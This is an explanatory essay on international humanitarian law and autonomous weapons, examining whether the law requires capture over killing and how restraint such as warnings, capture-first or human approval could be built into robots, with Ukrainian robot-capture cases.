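# Building restraint beyond the legal minimum into autonomous weapons

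## What the law of war requires and what goes beyond it

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, but gives much less protection to enemy soldiers who are still in the fight. An attacker may kill one who is asleep, retreating or unarmed, even if shouting a warning or waiting ten minutes would probably have led to the soldier's capture. Armed forces often hold their own troops to stricter rules, sometimes out of conscience and sometimes because prisoners are useful and bystander deaths are politically damaging. Restraint beyond the law is a limit on force that an actor adopts even though it reads the law as permitting the attack.

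Soldiers can keep restraint beyond the legal minimum in mind themselves. For a weapon that picks its own targets, someone has to specify the limit in advance, check that the weapon stays within it, and stop others from removing it when it becomes inconvenient. This requires some idea of where the legal minimum lies.

### The basic rules

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States never joined it. But Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, note in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of the treaty's rules on the conduct of hostilities reflect customary law, which binds even states that never joined the treaty.

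The rule of distinction (Article 48) requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct their operations only against military targets. Gunners may shell a tank depot but not the apartment block across the road. When attackers are unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat him as one. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Troops may shoot a farmer while he fires a mortar at them, but not a week later when he is farming again.

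Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) bars an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Flattening a crowded market to kill one sentry would violate this rule. The term misleads newcomers because in police work "proportionate force" means force matched to the threat a suspect poses. In IHL, the harm that counts is civilian deaths, injuries and property damage, not the deaths of enemy fighters. An air force that kills forty soldiers in a barracks when killing four would have served its purpose does not raise a proportionality issue, provided no civilians were nearby.

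Article 57 adds precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if they learn that the target is civilian or that the expected civilian harm is excessive. The standard example is bombing an arms factory at night, when its civilian workers are at home. These duties, too, mainly protect civilians.

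The permission to kill enemy soldiers at any time follows from Article 43, which makes members of the armed forces combatants, and from the absence of any condition that a combatant must be dangerous when attacked, though no article states it outright. Lawyers use the term status-based targeting for attacking people because they belong to the enemy's forces, whatever threat they pose at the time. An army may, for example, fire a missile at a platoon in its bunks. Wars against rebels and other armed groups have no formal combatant status, but *Who Counts as a Combatant* (2025) explains that a state may target members of an organized armed group on the same basis for as long as they have a continuous combat function.

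The main protection for enemy fighters themselves is Article 41, which protects anyone who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. This includes people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A rifleman who drops his weapon and raises his hands is no longer a lawful target. The article also covers people the attacker should have recognized as hors de combat, so an honest failure to notice is not always an excuse.

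The law of war judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear screams and look at a man before firing, with a pilot strafing the same trench, who can do neither. The law therefore expects more of the infantryman. By the same reasoning, what users can expect an autonomous weapon to recognize depends largely on its distance from the target and the quality of its sensors.

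### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view and trace it to the US Department of Defense, the ICRC and Human Rights Watch, which agree on little else about these weapons. In 2026, a United Nations expert group settled on similar wording for lethal autonomous weapons, adding that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life.

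The standard definition of an autonomous weapon is very broad and does not mention artificial intelligence. It covers missiles that home on radar signals, the guns that warships use against incoming missiles, and landmines, which explode when stepped on without further human action. Some definitions are much narrower. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which let it say truthfully that it owned none. Lundgren and Wood accept the broad definition as a base and would add detail for each purpose. The definition is still disputed. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. The broad definition is good enough for building in restraint, because mines and drones raise the same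 problem. In both cases, humans make their choices before the weapon encounters its target.

Autonomy also comes in degrees. Schmitt and Thurnher distinguish semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that chases an aircraft the pilot has chosen, from human-supervised ones, such as the Patriot air-defence system, which can fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A fully autonomous weapon needs no operator to watch it, but people still program its parameters and decide to send it to a particular place.

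A decision-support system, by contrast, proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. An officer who picks a building from a ranked list has a particular target in front of him, even if he has little time to question it. The user of an autonomous weapon may not. Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023), in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that these weapons work from preprogrammed target profiles and are partly triggered by their surroundings, so the people who deploy one will not necessarily know whom it will strike, or when and where. An order to the person who approves targets can therefore restrain the use of a decision-support system until the strike, but restraints on an autonomous weapon have to be in place before launch unless someone keeps a working link to it.

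### The law binds people

After ten years of talks between governments, Bruun and colleagues reported that it was well established that IHL applies to humans and not to machines. A commander who deploys a robot can therefore violate Article 48, but the robot itself cannot. States also seem to agree that existing law allows commanders to rely on autonomous functions when carrying out these duties, and that such reliance has limits, but they dispute where those limits lie. At a workshop the institute held in 2022, legal experts gave reasons for having limits, including that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine and that some rules require judgements in context that sensor readings cannot replace.

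Wood draws the stronger conclusion that any breach of the rule of distinction must lie in the human decision to use a particular machine in a particular place. Critics say that autonomous weapons breach the rule because they cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Wood replies that distinction regulates uses of weapons more than weapons themselves, relying on Article 49, which defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary". Wood reasons that an act needs an agent, and that a machine is not one because it executes a process that a human started, much as a shell follows the path on which the gunner put it.

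In one example, an enemy command centre in a city has up to ten civilians inside, mostly cleaners and secretaries, and is important enough to justify as many as twenty civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will kill everyone in the building, or send in a small armed drone. The drone recognizes uniforms well but weapons less well, and will probably kill three to five civilians because it mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that Article 57 obliges the attacker to prefer the drone because fewer civilians will die. The drone does in a sense pick out the civilians it kills, which looks worse than killing them as bystanders, but Wood answers that the attacker has aimed both weapons at the same lawful target and that the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all.

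This is a good answer to the blanket claim that autonomous weapons are unlawful, but the law still applies to weapons themselves. Article 51(4) covers means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and Article 36 requires a state to examine the legality of each new weapon before using it, a process known as a weapons review. Schmitt and Thurnher, who oppose a ban, accept that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves. The example also favours the argument because the attacker has chosen a single building. Bruun and colleagues found experts divided over whether a "specific military objective" can be a whole class of targets or must be one particular target. A robot that roams a district looking for anyone in uniform fits the first reading but may fail the second. Wood warns of grave risks from a weapon with no limits on how long or where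 it operates.

If the argument is even mostly right, nobody can tell from a machine's specifications whether its use will be lawful. Using the same robot may be lawful in an empty trench but unlawful in a market.

### A robot and a lone soldier

Suppose a commander sends an armed ground robot to hold a stretch of abandoned trench, and it finds one enemy soldier there, clearly identifiable by his uniform. He is awake, unhurt and unarmed, and he has given no sign of surrender. No civilians are nearby, and he poses no immediate danger to anyone.

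On the usual reading of the law, the robot may shoot the unarmed man at once. Distinction is satisfied because he is a combatant. With no civilians present, there is no civilian harm to weigh under proportionality, and the duty of precaution requires only making sure that he is not a civilian. Article 41 does not protect him merely because he is unarmed. (Some lawyers would say that a man at the robot's mercy is already "in the power" of the enemy, but most have not understood the phrase that way.) The attack must stop if he surrenders, and Article 40 forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Three further rules, which go beyond the law, would each change what happens next.

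Under a warning rule, the robot must announce itself and wait a set time before firing. This gives the soldier a chance to surrender and so gain the protection of Article 41. IHL already imposes similar duties toward other people. Article 57 requires advance warning, where circumstances permit, of attacks that may affect civilians. Article 42 gives aircrew who have parachuted from a stricken aircraft into enemy territory a chance to surrender once they land, unless they are plainly committing a hostile act. No article gives a soldier on foot the same chance, which suggests that the drafters intended no general duty to offer it. A warning also sacrifices surprise, since the soldier can use the interval to run or call in artillery. Someone must decide how long the robot waits and what response it will accept.

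A capture-first rule goes further: the robot, or troops it can summon, must try to take an enemy fighter prisoner whenever feasible, and the robot may fire only if the attempt fails. This protects even someone too frightened to respond to a warning. But the rule is much harder to specify, because the machine must be able to test whether capture is feasible, and an armed robot has no obvious way to take custody of anyone. If unusual conditions of combat prevent the captors from evacuating a prisoner, Article 41(3) requires them to release him and take feasible precautions for his safety.

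A human-approval rule requires the robot to hold its fire until a person authorizes the shot. The rule alone does not guarantee the soldier any protection, because the person may lawfully approve the shot immediately. It adds a human judgement about this particular soldier and makes someone accountable for it. For this shot, the robot is also no longer an autonomous weapon as defined above. Schmitt and Thurnher predicted that armed forces would come under pressure to give up such approval because it takes more staff, fails when the enemy jams the link, and may be too slow for the pace of future combat.

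### Where restraint can sit

Any of these rules can sit in four places, which differ mostly in who can undo the rule and how quickly.

A restraint beyond the legal minimum can be an order. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that specify when, where and how forces may use force, often more narrowly than the law does. A commander might forbid his units to send out a robot unless its warning mode is on, but he or his superior can cancel that order with a message. The restraint can also be an adjustable setting, such as a waiting time that the operator enters before launch, though the operator can usually set that time to zero. Wood treats engagement parameters and limits on area and duration as ordinary ways to keep a weapon predictable, and the same controls can also restrict a weapon more than the law requires.

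A fixed design is harder to undo. If the engineers build the firing circuit so that it stays open until the loudspeaker has played, an operator in the field cannot skip the warning, though the manufacturer or a well-equipped workshop still could. Finally, the restraint can be a promise to someone outside the chain of command. A supplier may sell the robot only on condition that the buyer keeps the warning, or states may agree by treaty to require one. If the other side finds out and has some means of responding, breaking such a promise has consequences that cancelling one's own order does not.

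Which restraints go beyond the law also depends on the treaties a state has joined. States that joined the Ottawa Convention are legally required to give up antipersonnel mines. The United States did not join, so any limit it places on these mines beyond its other legal obligations is policy.

The line can also move without a new treaty, because it depends on how a state reads existing rules. In *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* (2023), the US Department of Defense described a legal duty to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. On that reading, a programmer who makes a robot hold its fire when a person's status is in doubt is implementing the law. The case of the lone soldier is more deeply disputed. Greenawalt (2018), in *Targeted Capture*, defends a wartime duty to use less restrictive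 means, such as capture, where they would readily neutralize the target. This is close to the contested least harmful means rule, under which an attacker should not wound an enemy he can capture or kill one he can wound. If an army accepts such a duty, much of the capture-first rule is already law that no commander may waive, whereas an army that rejects the duty can adopt the same rule as policy and later drop it.

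## The dispute over whether the law already requires the least harmful means

The least harmful means rule is best known from the writing of Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC. No treaty states the rule explicitly, and lawyers have argued since the 1970s over whether the treaties imply it. The argument grew much fiercer in 2009, when the ICRC relied on Pictet in published guidance.

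### Section IX of the Interpretive Guidance

The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) is mostly about civilians who join in the fighting and how long they lose their protection from direct attack. In Section IX, its most disputed part, the ICRC writes that even after that protection is lost, an attacker may use no more force than is "actually necessary" in the circumstances for a legitimate military purpose. This limit also protects soldiers, since it covers everyone who may lawfully be attacked directly.

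The ICRC's reasoning starts from a gap in the treaties, which ban certain weapons, treachery and orders to take no prisoners but otherwise do not specify how much violence an attacker may use against a lawful target. The treaties only withhold protection from "attacks", meaning acts of violence, and the ICRC infers that this does not give an attacker the right to kill a lawful target in all circumstances. It adds that the absence of such a right does not create a duty to capture in every case.

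The ICRC turns to two principles to fill the gap. Military necessity, which it defines using Britain's 2004 manual on the law of armed conflict, permits only the force needed to make the enemy submit as early as possible with the least loss of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering and destruction that serve no such need. On this view, the two principles together limit lawful force to what the attacker actually needs, even where no treaty forbids more. The ICRC insists that they only guide the interpretation of specific rules and never override them, but this is a large restriction to derive from interpretation.

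The ICRC expects Section IX to change little in battles between large armies. It matters more as the attacker gains control over the area, and most in operations that resemble policing. For example, an unarmed civilian who phones targeting information to an air force from a restaurant is a lawful target, but if the opposing side firmly controls the district, it may be able to arrest him without extra danger to anyone. Attackers need not run additional risks to take an armed enemy alive. But the ICRC writes that it would "defy basic notions of humanity" to kill an enemy or deny him a chance to surrender where there is manifestly no need for lethal force.

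About forty legal experts argued over a draft of this section in Geneva in February 2008, at the last meeting held to prepare the guidance. Nils Melzer, an ICRC legal adviser and the guidance's main author, recorded the discussion in *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2008). Some experts wanted to delete the section, objecting that the group had met to define direct participation, not to regulate force against everybody, and that a duty to "capture rather than kill" had no basis in treaties or in what states do.

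One group argued that necessity and humanity have no legal force of their own, because the treaty drafters had already balanced them in each specific rule. Germany had once claimed that necessity could excuse breaches of the laws of war, a doctrine called *Kriegsraison* that courts rejected after the Second World War. These experts reasoned that if necessity cannot loosen the rules, humanity cannot tighten them. The comparison is weakened by the fact that loosening a rule contradicts its text, while limiting force that no rule regulates does not. Their objection still has some weight, because states that left the amount of force unregulated may have meant to leave it to their commanders.

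Others doubted that soldiers could apply Section IX. A former infantry officer told the meeting that two armed enemy fighters had once stepped out of a hut in front of him during a village patrol. He shot both from three feet away without thinking about capture, and he believed that no law should require soldiers to second-guess such a decision. His case is a poor test of the section because the men were armed and near enough to kill him. A harder question was whether a commander would have to send infantry even when aircraft would suffice, since a bomber cannot take prisoners. The organizers answered only that the section would not restrict options reasonably necessary for a legitimate operational goal.

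Supporters replied that Section IX was needed because the rest of the guidance allows states to attack members of armed groups even between operations, which is often when capture is easiest. They feared that without some limit, armies would read the guidance as permission to kill an unarmed rebel leader visiting his family without first considering whether to arrest him. One expert proposed, as a compromise, confining the duty to areas under the attacker's effective territorial control. But nobody could agree on what that meant where, for instance, twenty fighters held a compound inside a city that the government otherwise controlled. The final text treats control as one factor among several.

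In a footnote to that text, the ICRC concedes that the experts remained split, but adds that none had claimed an attacker could lawfully kill someone where there was manifestly no military need. The record of the 2008 meeting is hard to reconcile with that claim. According to Melzer, several experts held that reasonable commanders avoid unnecessary force but that no law obliges them to refrain from excessive force on the battlefield. As a matter of good practice, though, no expert thought it appropriate to kill unarmed enemies whom a unit could clearly capture without undue risk.

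Later critics also denied that Section IX states existing law. Jann Kleffner, an international lawyer, asked in the title of a 2012 article whether the section meant the end of proportionality in IHL "as we know it". Proportionality weighs harm to civilians, so a rule that also counted harm to the target would change it substantially. Kleffner also noted that the ICRC had not relied on the ban on superfluous injury, the treaty rule Pictet had tied his maxim to.

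### The Israeli judgment of 2006

The ICRC cites one court ruling in support of Section IX. In December 2006 the Supreme Court of Israel decided a challenge to the army's targeted killings, brought by the Public Committee against Torture in Israel. It held that the army may not attack a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities if it can use a less harmful means, such as arrest and trial. The court accepted that arrest is sometimes impossible, sometimes endangers bystanders more than an attack would, and sometimes carries a risk to soldiers "so great" that the law does not require an arrest. That wording suggests that soldiers must accept some risk, whereas the ICRC asks them to accept none.

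According to Melzer, one expert at the 2008 meeting took the ruling to apply only in occupied territory. Another objected that Israel normally carried out these killings in Gaza, which in that expert's view it did not effectively control. The court's wording supports the objection. The court observed that arrest may be especially practical under occupation because the army controls the area. Occupation may therefore make capture feasible, but the duty does not depend on it.

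Civilian status matters much more to the ruling. The court was deciding what the army may do to civilians who fight, and they regain their protection when they stop. Uniformed soldiers have no such protection to regain. *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman, 2013) stretches the ruling by describing it as one about disabling an "enemy combatant". Critics at the 2008 meeting said that the court had borrowed from human rights law and had adopted a duty that Israel already accepted as policy. One national court's decision on those grounds is weak support for a worldwide rule about soldiers.

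### Goodman's argument from the treaty

Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, reaches almost the same conclusion as the ICRC but bases it on the text of Protocol I. He defends Pictet's maxim with one more step: capture comes before injury, light injury before grave injury, and injury before death. He illustrates it with two invented cases. In the first, a special forces unit finds an enemy commander in the shower with his back turned, unaware of them. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In the second, a platoon with time to spare finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well with a handgun, no food and no rope, and drops three grenades on him. Many military lawyers would call both killings lawful.

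The argument begins with Article 35(2), which prohibits weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Goodman traces the idea to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Its signatories agreed that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, that disabling men is enough, and that weapons which make death inevitable go too far. If the aim is to disable the enemy, an injury that doesn't help do so is superfluous. Death is the gravest injury, so killing a soldier is superfluous when capture would disable him just as well at no risk to the attacker.

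Goodman uses the drafting history as evidence that governments understood the ban this way. In 1971 the ICRC told government experts that humanity requires an army to prefer capture to wounding and wounding to killing. It also suggested extending the old rule on weapons to methods of warfare, as Article 35 now does. In 1973 a group of experts, most of them from governments, endorsed the full maxim. The following year Hans Blix, speaking for Sweden at the treaty conference, said that an attacker with two roughly equal ways of disabling an enemy must choose the less injurious one. Switzerland entirely agreed, and Australia recalled that it was better to wound an enemy than to kill him.

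Pictet made a similar proposal later in 1974, at a conference on conventional weapons in Lucerne, and critics of the rule say that governments rejected it there. They rely on an essay by Frits Kalshoven, the conference's rapporteur, who wrote that a soldier cannot carry a weapon for every situation as a golfer carries a bag of clubs. Goodman points out that Kalshoven, later in the essay, thought Pictet's argument untenable if taken literally but fully convincing when addressed to those who decide how to arm the forces and to commanders with a choice of weapons. People like these make most of the choices about an autonomous weapon, in advance and with time to think.

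The history proves less than Goodman claims. Most of it concerns which weapons states should give up. The 1973 experts arrived at the maxim while explaining the ban on expanding bullets, and the Lucerne conference was also about weapons. Article 35(2) covers things "of a nature" to cause needless injury, and firing a rifle at someone who could have been captured does not change the rifle's nature. Under a US military handbook that Goodman cites, the test is what a weapon does inevitably or in normal use. Goodman answers that using a lawful weapon can still be unlawful when it brings no military benefit. That may be right, but remarks by a few delegations do not show that states in general agreed to a duty to take prisoners.

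Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, made a similar objection in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013), denying that Article 35(2) supports any such duty. In *Guest Post* (2013), Goodman called it extravagant of Heller to claim that no scholar reads the article as Goodman does. Goodman could point to at least one, Henri Meyrowitz, who thought the article covers "superfluous death". Goodman admits, however, that Protocol I does not expressly codify his reading. Much of his support comes from the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty. Pictet apparently played a significant part in drafting that commentary, so it is weak evidence of what governments had agreed to.

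Goodman has a better argument under Article 41, the rule on fighters who are hors de combat. The article protects anyone "in the power of an adverse Party" and lists surrender as a separate ground for protection. Earlier treaties used narrower wording. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war protected people whom the enemy had captured, and its 1949 successor protected those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy. According to the ICRC commentary, the 1977 wording covers people whom nobody has yet apprehended, including troops at the mercy of an enemy with overwhelming firepower. On that reading, the commander in the shower is already hors de combat, and deliberately killing him would be a war crime.

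The drafting history is ambiguous here too. In 1970 the UN Secretary-General proposed protecting any combatant who obviously had no weapons left, whether or not he surrendered. The ICRC's 1973 draft covered an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". Uruguay, Venezuela and Spain objected to that phrase, and the final text does not contain it. Goodman thinks the drafters meant the broader wording about being in the enemy's power to cover this case, but they may equally have decided that being unarmed was not enough to qualify for protection.

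Goodman limits the duty to cases where killing is manifestly unnecessary, meaning that capture would work equally well and would not endanger the attackers. In a post for Lawfare, a blog on national security law, he called this the "lesser evil" rule. He also lists limits that would make the rule easier to accept, each of which meets a serious objection. It could bind commanders and planners but not soldiers in the heat of battle, presume that an attack is lawful until someone shows otherwise, and carry no criminal liability. With all of these limits in place, though, the rule would seldom protect anyone on an active front, because attackers there rarely know that capture would be safe.

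### The replies

Michael Schmitt replied in the same issue of the journal with *Wound, capture, or kill* (Schmitt, 2013). He denies that IHL requires soldiers to minimize harm to enemy fighters or to capture them when feasible. In his view, soldiers seldom have a real opportunity to wound instead of kill, and existing law does not oblige them to take it when they do.

His argument from the treaty text, which Goodman reports from an earlier article, compares the rules on civilians with those on combatants. When an attacker can choose between targets that offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires him to attack the one that endangers civilians least. No article requires a similar choice to protect enemy soldiers. Schmitt had also attacked the word "actually" in Section IX, because a soldier who reasonably believed that force was necessary could break the rule if the force later proved unnecessary.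 This criticism of the wording is fair. The ICRC would have avoided the problem by keeping "reasonably required" from a 2007 draft, although the final text does refer to the commander's own assessment.

Schmitt would, however, extend hors de combat status to fighters whom the attackers have "effectively captured", and he accepts that this will often lead to Goodman's result on different grounds. The commander in the shower would presumably be safe on either view. But Schmitt would still allow soldiers to shoot an enemy whom they could take prisoner but have not yet trapped, whereas Goodman would first ask whether they could capture him as effectively and without danger.

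The American law professors Geoffrey Corn, Laurie Blank, Chris Jenks and Eric Talbot Jensen take a harder line in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule* (2013). They argue that an identified enemy remains a lawful target until wounds, sickness or capture make him physically unable to fight. If he is unhurt, it is up to him to surrender. They call Protocol I the most humanitarian treaty ever written on the conduct of war, so they take its silence on any duty to use the least harmful means as strong evidence that lawyers should not read one into it.

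Corn and colleagues also object to treating an enemy soldier like a police suspect. Police may use deadly force because of what a particular person threatens to do. An army attacks soldiers because they belong to an organization it is trying to defeat, which, in their view, is why it may fire without first assessing the threat each soldier poses. This explains status-based targeting well, but it doesn't explain why killing should be preferable to capture when both are equally easy, since capture also removes the soldier from the enemy's forces.

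The answer may be that capturing and killing are seldom equally easy. In another of Goodman's cases, ten soldiers meet an unarmed enemy who will not give up without a fight. They could overpower him, but they shoot him because walking back to camp with a prisoner would take longer and use more resources. If saving time counts as military necessity, the rule hardly ever applies; otherwise, soldiers must accept delays and use more resources to spare an enemy. Goodman leaves open whether the rule goes that far.

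The practical objection to the rule is that it would make soldiers hesitate. US soldiers train to fire three-round bursts at the centre of the body once they have identified an enemy and decided to attack. Corn and colleagues, three of whom have sixty-two years of military experience between them, argue that a soldier who stops to consider gentler means endangers himself and his unit. They also want rules that armies can teach easily, soldiers can apply under fire, and investigators can enforce afterwards. The argument from soldiers' risk may not hold for machines, and this is now a practical question because robots are taking prisoners in Ukraine. The demand for clear rules certainly applies to machines, since a condition like "manifestly unnecessary" is harder to code and test than a ten-second pause.

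Corn and colleagues quote Jens David Ohlin for the point that IHL has no codified duty to attempt capture. Ohlin thinks much of the confusion comes from the word "necessity", which has different meanings in human rights law, the law on when states may go to war, and IHL. In human rights law, which governs policing, killing is necessary only if nothing milder will do. Military necessity has traditionally been more permissive, covering measures that help defeat the enemy and that no rule forbids. In Ohlin's view, anyone who derives a duty to capture from military necessity is applying the stricter policing standard. But armies have not always defined military necessity so loosely. A 1956 US Army field manual limits it to "indispensable" measures, which is hard to reconcile with killing someone who could be captured just as easily.

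Greenawalt bases his defence of a wartime duty on military necessity alone, without drawing on human rights law. He finds two limits in the principle. The first concerns reasons, and bars an army from choosing killing over capture in order to take revenge, raise morale, spare its diplomats embarrassment or avoid the legal obligations that come with a trial. The second is objective, and requires that lethal force offer some recognizable military advantage.

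The limit on reasons would rule out the killing in one of Goodman's cases, in which planners conclude that capture would be the better military option but decide to kill because holding the man would harm diplomatic relations. Enforcing the limit would be difficult, since officials rarely write such motives down. Goodman quotes an adviser to President Obama who recalled that the difficulty of detaining terrorism suspects was never openly discussed as a reason to kill them but was "always a back-of-the-mind thing". Greenawalt's argument for a duty relies on fewer assumptions about what the drafters of Protocol I intended than the others do. It would also restrict attackers less than Pictet's would, because a genuine military reason for preferring to kill satisfies both limits.

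### Treaty silence and restrained practice

Protocol I doesn't state a general duty to prefer capture, and this is strong evidence against one. Such a duty would affect almost every attack on soldiers, and the drafters spelled out much smaller duties, such as the one in Article 42 to give parachuting aircrew a chance to surrender. The omission is weaker evidence about a soldier who is already helpless, because the wording of Article 41 might cover him. Another possible basis for a duty is the Martens clause, a provision in treaties since 1899 that leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity where no written rule applies. Opponents at the 2008 meeting answered that the clause fills gaps, and that there is no gap here because the treaties make combatants lawful targets. But their status as lawful targets establishes only that an attacker may use violence against them, without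 settling how much.

The other evidence is what armies do. A rule of customary law requires both consistent practice by states and their belief that they are legally bound to follow it. Goodman shows that armies often hold back, with examples such as a British instruction card that lets soldiers fire only at someone who is about to endanger life, and only if nothing else will stop him. Critics reply, correctly, that rules of engagement mix legal duties with tactics and politics. An order to hold fire shows restraint, but without a stated reason it cannot show that the commander felt legally bound.

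Goodman answers that the critics cannot point to states that kill needlessly and claim a legal right to do so, but states are unlikely to publicize such conduct. By contrast, one expert at the 2008 meeting knew of no state that had even charged a soldier or commander with using excessive force against combatants on the battlefield. If armies believed the law prohibited such force, one might expect at least a few cases, although a rule without criminal penalties would leave little trace in the courts.

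This argument may discourage restraint. According to Melzer, several experts thought armies had good reason to keep their rules of engagement secret in court, because a judge might mistake a tactical choice for a legal obligation. A government that expects its voluntary limits to become law has a reason to hide them or not adopt them. The same would apply to limits in a weapon's software. A state that wants to remain free to change such a limit can say, when it announces the limit, that it is acting as a matter of policy.

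### What states and their manuals say

Greenawalt reports that the Pentagon's Law of War Manual squarely rejects any obligation to choose less harmful means, although US officials have expressed a policy preference for capture in counterterrorism operations since 2011. The manual's 2023 revision added the presumption of protection described earlier, but that protects only people whose status is in doubt, not enemies in uniform.

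Other states have addressed the question less directly. The ICRC points out that NATO's glossary and the French, German and Swiss manuals define military necessity in much the same way as the British one. These definitions support the idea that needless force is unlawful, but a duty to capture goes further. Colombia's 2009 manual of operational law comes closer to such a duty. It limits force against enemy fighters but, in a passage Goodman quotes, does not require troops to take "unacceptable risks" or lose operational effectiveness. For Israel, the relevant source is its court's ruling on civilians who fight.

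A generous reading of hors de combat has wider support. A 1987 US Navy handbook protected combatants from attack once they were "no longer capable of resistance". Goodman found the same provision in Ecuador and similar ones in the manuals or laws of sixteen other states, including Britain, Australia, India and South Korea. These provisions support Schmitt's compromise more than Pictet's maxim, since a healthy soldier who can run or fight with his hands may still be capable of resistance.

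Recent work by military lawyers gives little sign that the rule has gained acceptance. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, summarized a workshop on targeting law for the US Naval War College. The participants were academics, including Blank and Jensen, and military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain. The summary of the law covers distinction for objects and for persons, precautions, and proportionality, but has no separate heading for less harmful means. The participants spoke for themselves, not their governments, but one would expect such an outline from practitioners who regard the old reading as settled.

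### The lone soldier under each reading

The soldier in the abandoned trench is in uniform, awake, unhurt and unarmed. Corn and colleagues hold that a commander may let the robot fire on him because he is physically able to fight and has not surrendered.

Under Schmitt's approach, the robot must not shoot the soldier if he is effectively captured. He probably is if the robot blocks the only way out and he has no means of resisting. If he can still run down the trench, he remains a target.

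Goodman would also protect him if he is at the robot's mercy. Even if he is not, Goodman would forbid shooting him when capture would obviously be just as effective and would endanger nobody. That might be true if friendly troops are round the corner. If the robot is alone and cannot take anyone into custody, capture is not equally effective, so this part of the argument does not protect him.

Under Section IX of the ICRC's guidance, the answer would depend partly on who controls the area. Deep behind the attacker's lines, the attacker would probably have to offer a chance to surrender before firing, but on a contested front Section IX might require nothing beyond the ordinary rules. The Israeli judgment does not apply because the target is a soldier, not a civilian.

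Under Greenawalt's test, whether a killing was lawful would depend on why the commander preferred it to capture. If no one could collect a prisoner and the man would otherwise rejoin his unit, there is a military reason to fire. If troops could easily have collected him, and the commander set the robot to shoot to avoid dealing with lawyers and bad publicity over prisoners, the killing would be unlawful.

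## Ukrainian robots that take prisoners

Under several of these readings, it matters whether anyone could take the soldier in the trench prisoner. Since 2025, Ukrainian units have reported Russian soldiers surrendering to drones and ground robots. These cases show which parts of a surrender a machine can handle and which still need people nearby. They are not evidence of how an autonomous weapon would behave, because people controlled the machines remotely in every report that describes how they worked.

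### The Kharkiv and Lyman captures

On 9 July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had captured a fortified position in the Kharkiv region and taken prisoners without infantry. The fullest account is Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots*, which relies on the brigade's video and its operators' description. An explosive drone and a ground robot carrying three anti-tank mines blew up at the entrance to a dugout. Part of the dugout survived, so the crew received an order to hit it again. As another robot approached, two Russians held out a piece of cardboard on which they had written that they wanted to surrender. The crew sent a small quadcopter, and the men followed it to Ukrainian lines and lay down on the ground. Infantry then occupied the position. It had withstood two earlier assaults, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian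 Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*.

Almost all of this comes from the brigade, which did not give the date of the operation. CNN's *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko) also reports two prisoners and a pilot miles from the front, but says the brigade's claim to a historic first is hard to corroborate. The unit's commander told CNN that his men had taken the position "without a single shot being fired", though they used more than twenty kilograms of explosive. In the Philadelphia Inquirer's version (2025), a robot launched a rocket and broadcast the words "Surrender or die", and seventeen Russians came out. That may be a garbled account of the same event. The difference matters here because only the Inquirer's version includes a warning. In the brigade's version, the Russians took the initiative, and once they had shown the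 sign, Article 41 protected them, so the law already required the crew to spare them.

In April 2026 President Zelensky announced that unmanned machines alone had captured an enemy position for the first time, and that the Russians there had surrendered. He did not name the operation. Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t* identifies it as the July 2025 operation, while 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* suggests it was an assault in December 2025, after which Ukrainian troops reported finding corpses but no prisoners.

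The second well-known capture appears in footage that the Ukrainian manufacturer DevDroid released on 27 January 2026. It shows three Russians surrendering to the company's Droid TW-7.62, a ground robot armed with a machine gun. They approach one at a time, take off their gear and lie down next to the robot. *The Advance of Robots on the Ukrainian Front* (Hambling, 2026) describes one of them as covered in blood. *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers* (Litnarovych) cites unnamed sources who place the capture near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, and credit the same brigade.

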